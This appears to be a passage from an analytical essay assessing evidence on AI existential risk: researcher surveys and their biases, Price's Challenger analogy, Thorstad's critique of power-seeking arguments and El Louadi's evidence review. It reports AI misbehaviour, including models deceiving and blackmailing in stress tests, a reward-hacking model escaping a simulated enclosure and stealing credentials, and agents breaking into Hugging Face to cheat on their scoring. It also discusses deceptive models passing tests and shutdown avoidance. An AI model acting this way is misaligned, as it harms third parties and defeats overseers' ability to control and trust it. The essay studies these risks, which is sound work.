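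By 2026 insiders and outsiders were also writing together. Hinton, Bengio, the longtermist philosopher Hilary Greaves and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic all co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). So did Eric Horvitz, whose 2009 panel had doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. He evidently thinks the possibility is worth studying, though he may not expect it to happen.

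A legislator should count the experts who reject the concern as well as those who endorse it. Yann LeCun, who knows the technology as well as Hinton does, thinks the fear is absurd. When the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* questioned 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries, three mathematics professors put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, while a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a figure.

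### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey of the whole profession should be less biased than a list of famous names. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four such surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. AI Impacts has taken money from Open Philanthropy, but it surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals, most of whom have no connection with effective altruism.

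*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, some of whom estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The results of the 2024 survey came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them.

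| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 researchers, 2023 | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2,704 researchers, 2023 | Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9% |
| 1,489 researchers, 2024 | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, in three wordings | 10% | 18.2% |
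| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | A question adapted from the first | 40–60% band | 50.5% |

The second row comes from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. In the first and third rows, the means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The median doubled in a year while the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion may have been enough to move the median from 5 to 10.

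The Harvard result, from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), shows how much survey results depend on who chooses to answer. The organisers had also changed the wording slightly, but most of the gap probably arose because people worried about AI are more likely to attend events about it.

The surveys of researchers may have a milder form of the same problem. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) pointed out that only 15 per cent of those invited in 2023 had replied, and that researchers who were not worried may have ignored the email, though the reader acknowledged that the organisers had tried to reduce this bias. In 2024 the response rate was about 10 per cent, and 51 per cent of those who answered the extinction questions put the chance at 10 per cent or more. The results cannot rule out the extreme case in which everyone who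 did not answer would have given a lower figure, which would make the worried group only about 4 per cent of those invited.

The bias could also go the other way. Portfolio.hu reports that the survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Some of these people are very worried. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research recorded with current and former laboratory staff. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. But Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not representative.

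Wording affects the answers too. In 2024 the researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098, 56 years later, though the two questions are nearly the same. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that dates from the question about tasks have been reported far more widely. If wording can shift researchers' answers about automation this much, their estimates of extinction need a very wide margin of error. Expertise in building AI systems also does not make them experts in forecasting how those systems will affect the world.

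Researchers can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry more about other risks. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio.hu notes that in a different study of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern.

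They also disagreed about policy. In 2024, 34 per cent thought faster progress would be best for humanity, and the same share preferred slower progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a later survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. The questions were different, so opinion may have changed less than these figures suggest.

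Readers also need to check how a survey defines catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But the survey counted a financial loss of over $100 billion as catastrophic, which humanity would easily survive.

Despite these faults, the surveys are good evidence that people other than effective altruists and their grantees take the danger seriously, though they are a poor guide to how large it is.

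### Price and the space shuttle

Huw Price argues that a small chance of an enormous disaster deserves attention, so he does not need a precise estimate. He illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before the launch, Roger Boisjoly and four other engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets argued for hours that freezing weather could make the rubber seals fail. Their managers at first agreed to recommend a delay, but overruled the engineers after NASA officials reacted with open scorn.

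Price argues that safety experts often say things other people do not want to hear, which gives those people a reason to attack the experts' character. He thinks decision-makers should ignore such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. Somebody's strange hopes for the year 3000 generally do not bear on it, but a funder's influence can, as the example of the five experts shows.

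Price also argues that the burden of proof should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent, whereas emergency rooms examine many healthy people to avoid missing a heart attack. He thinks AI should be treated more like a possible heart attack, so people who dismiss the danger need much stronger evidence than people who want it investigated.

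Price acknowledges that the comparison is too favorable to the AI doomsayers in one respect, because Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the system they were worried about, while nobody has yet built a superintelligent machine. A launch delay would also have harmed NASA much less than a long pause in AI development might harm patients waiting for new treatments.

Critics accept some of Price's principle. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that a large asteroid could also wipe out humanity, yet governments spend little on preventing it because the probability is low. But governments do pay astronomers to look for asteroids, which is roughly the kind of attention Price wants for AI. His argument is a much stronger case for paying people to test AI systems than for stopping development.

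### Predictions and incidents

Experts' forecasts have moved in the direction that people worried about AI expected. In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the median date for machines that could outperform people at every task went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The researchers had evidently underestimated how fast AI would advance. But these are still only forecasts. The machines have not arrived, and I. J. Good's forecasts in the 1960s were decades too early. People worried about AI could also be right about the speed of progress and wrong about the danger.

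Evidence about how AI systems behave is more useful, because it does not depend on anybody's reputation. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* summarises several of Anthropic's experiments. Models deceived people in stress tests and used blackmail in simulated workplaces. A study published in August 2026 tested a model that had been able to exploit flaws in its reward system during training. To complete its task, the model broke out of a simulated enclosure, stole credentials and attacked other systems. Researchers had set up these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the results show what models can do under pressure but not how often they would do it in ordinary use.

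OpenAI's agents did something similar outside a simulation in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how their test was scored and cheat on it. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack, belong to the network of safety organisations. But OpenAI itself had confirmed the intrusion, though it had strong commercial reasons to wish the attack had not happened.

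The agents' behaviour resembles what Wiener and Bostrom predicted. The agents pursued a narrow goal by means their makers did not want. But they did not try to take permanent control of anything, and Hubinger says the risk from existing models is low.

### Thorstad on the pursuit of power

Swoboda and colleagues observe that critics have mostly made the case against existential risk in blogs, interviews and newspaper articles, and have written few scholarly papers. The philosopher David Thorstad is an exception. There may be so few papers partly because donors have paid many more people to study the danger than to question it.

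Thorstad thinks that the usual argument about machines seeking power runs together three claims:

1. Power would help an agent to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore seek power.
3. They would seek so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Hardly anyone disputes the first claim, but a catastrophe requires the third. The first doesn't establish the third, since even people who want more money rarely rob banks to get it. Thorstad accepts that engineers will probably give machines slightly wrong goals. A machine that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea has a wrong goal but is harmless. To be dangerous, it would have to care far too little about what happens to people, or so much about something else that nothing could outweigh it.

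Most of the examples of badly learned goals involve very simple programs. One was trained to open chests with keys but learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad doubts that a model trained on most areas of human knowledge would misunderstand its task so badly.

He also examines a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which some people take as proof that most machines would resist being switched off. In a simplified version, a program can either shut down or enter a room and stay in whichever of three states it ranks highest. If its ranking of the four outcomes is random, shutting down comes first a quarter of the time, so three-quarters of such programs would avoid it.

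Thorstad replies that designers could replace the single shutdown state with thousands of harmless ones, such as counting different numbers of sheep. By the same reasoning, most programs would then choose to count sheep. If adding these states would not change what a clever machine does, then counting outcomes is not a good way to predict its behavior. Training also does not order a machine's preferences at random. A man who helps an old woman across the road could in theory have preferred to rob her, but his upbringing makes that unlikely, however many other ways he could harm her.

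This objection to the mathematics is convincing, but it depends on the upbringing being good. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a leading company and could presumably have explained why breaking into another firm's computers is wrong. They did it anyway to improve a test result, which is uncomfortably close to robbing the bank. The incident supports Thorstad's second claim, though it is not direct evidence for the third, and it weakens his reassurance that broadly trained models will behave sensibly.

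Thorstad's complaint that policy interest has gone further than the argument supports is fair, because nobody had established the third claim when governments began to act. But legislators have mostly imposed duties to test models and report incidents, which need a much weaker argument than a moratorium on advanced AI would. Thorstad also gives no probability in his paper, so someone could accept all his criticisms and still think the risk is far greater than one in 10 million, the level Price borrows from aviation.

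### El Louadi's search for evidence

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) of the University of Tunis looked for signs of the danger in the record of 2023 to 2025. He found no AI system that had kept improving itself, shown strategic awareness of its own or resisted every attempt to correct dangerous goals. Self-improvement experiments produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two rounds, and human researchers had devised all the major advances in design.

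Some of his figures support his argument less well than this summary suggests. He points out that yearly spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But by then the best models already answered most of the questions correctly, so they had few points left to gain. He also presents a smooth curve of AI progress as evidence that no sudden acceleration has occurred. But he says he calculated the curve by applying a smooth formula to the growth in computing power, so it could not have shown one.

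He emphasizes that 60 years have passed since Good described an intelligence explosion. But Good expected one only after somebody had built a machine better than people at designing machines, and nothing came close for nearly all of those 60 years, so the long wait is weak evidence against his prediction.

El Louadi's main finding still largely held a year later. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that can propose and test changes to itself, including some that make it better at improving itself further, but adds that such results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that progress could lead to one, according to Financial Express. Pachocki has access to unpublished evidence,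 but he also has a commercial interest in this forecast.

El Louadi also calls the fear of extinction an ideological distraction from the power of a few technology companies. Even if he is right, this adds nothing to his evidence about what the machines can do.

### What would change people's minds

El Louadi concedes that his data do not rule out a future acceleration, and asks for "concrete, replicable evidence" of the necessary abilities and failures. By his own reasoning, he should reconsider if a system kept improving without human designers, or if each advance began to require fewer resources than the one before.

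Richards and colleagues would worry more if machines could run the economy without people, or if governments gave AI control of weapons of mass destruction. These are clear tests, but by the time they had all been met, society might have little time left to respond. Thorstad wants a better argument that states its assumptions about how a machine is built and trained and what it can learn. An experiment in which a highly capable model repeatedly accepted mass harm to achieve an ordinary goal would answer much of his objection.

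People who fear AI say less about what would reassure them. Hubinger's main reason for alarm is that researchers have no plan for aligning a superintelligent machine and are not clearly on course to find one. His estimate of the risk should fall if independent researchers try hard to break an alignment method and fail. If AI did most AI research for several years without speeding it up, that would count against Good's intelligence explosion.

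Good behaviour in tests is only weak evidence that a model is safe, because a model with dangerous goals would have a reason to hide them. Suppose a safe model passes a test 99 per cent of the time and a deceptive one 90 per cent. A pass then raises the odds that the model is safe by only a tenth. Researchers would learn more by examining a model's internal workings, but Thorstad notes that even current systems are difficult to interpret.
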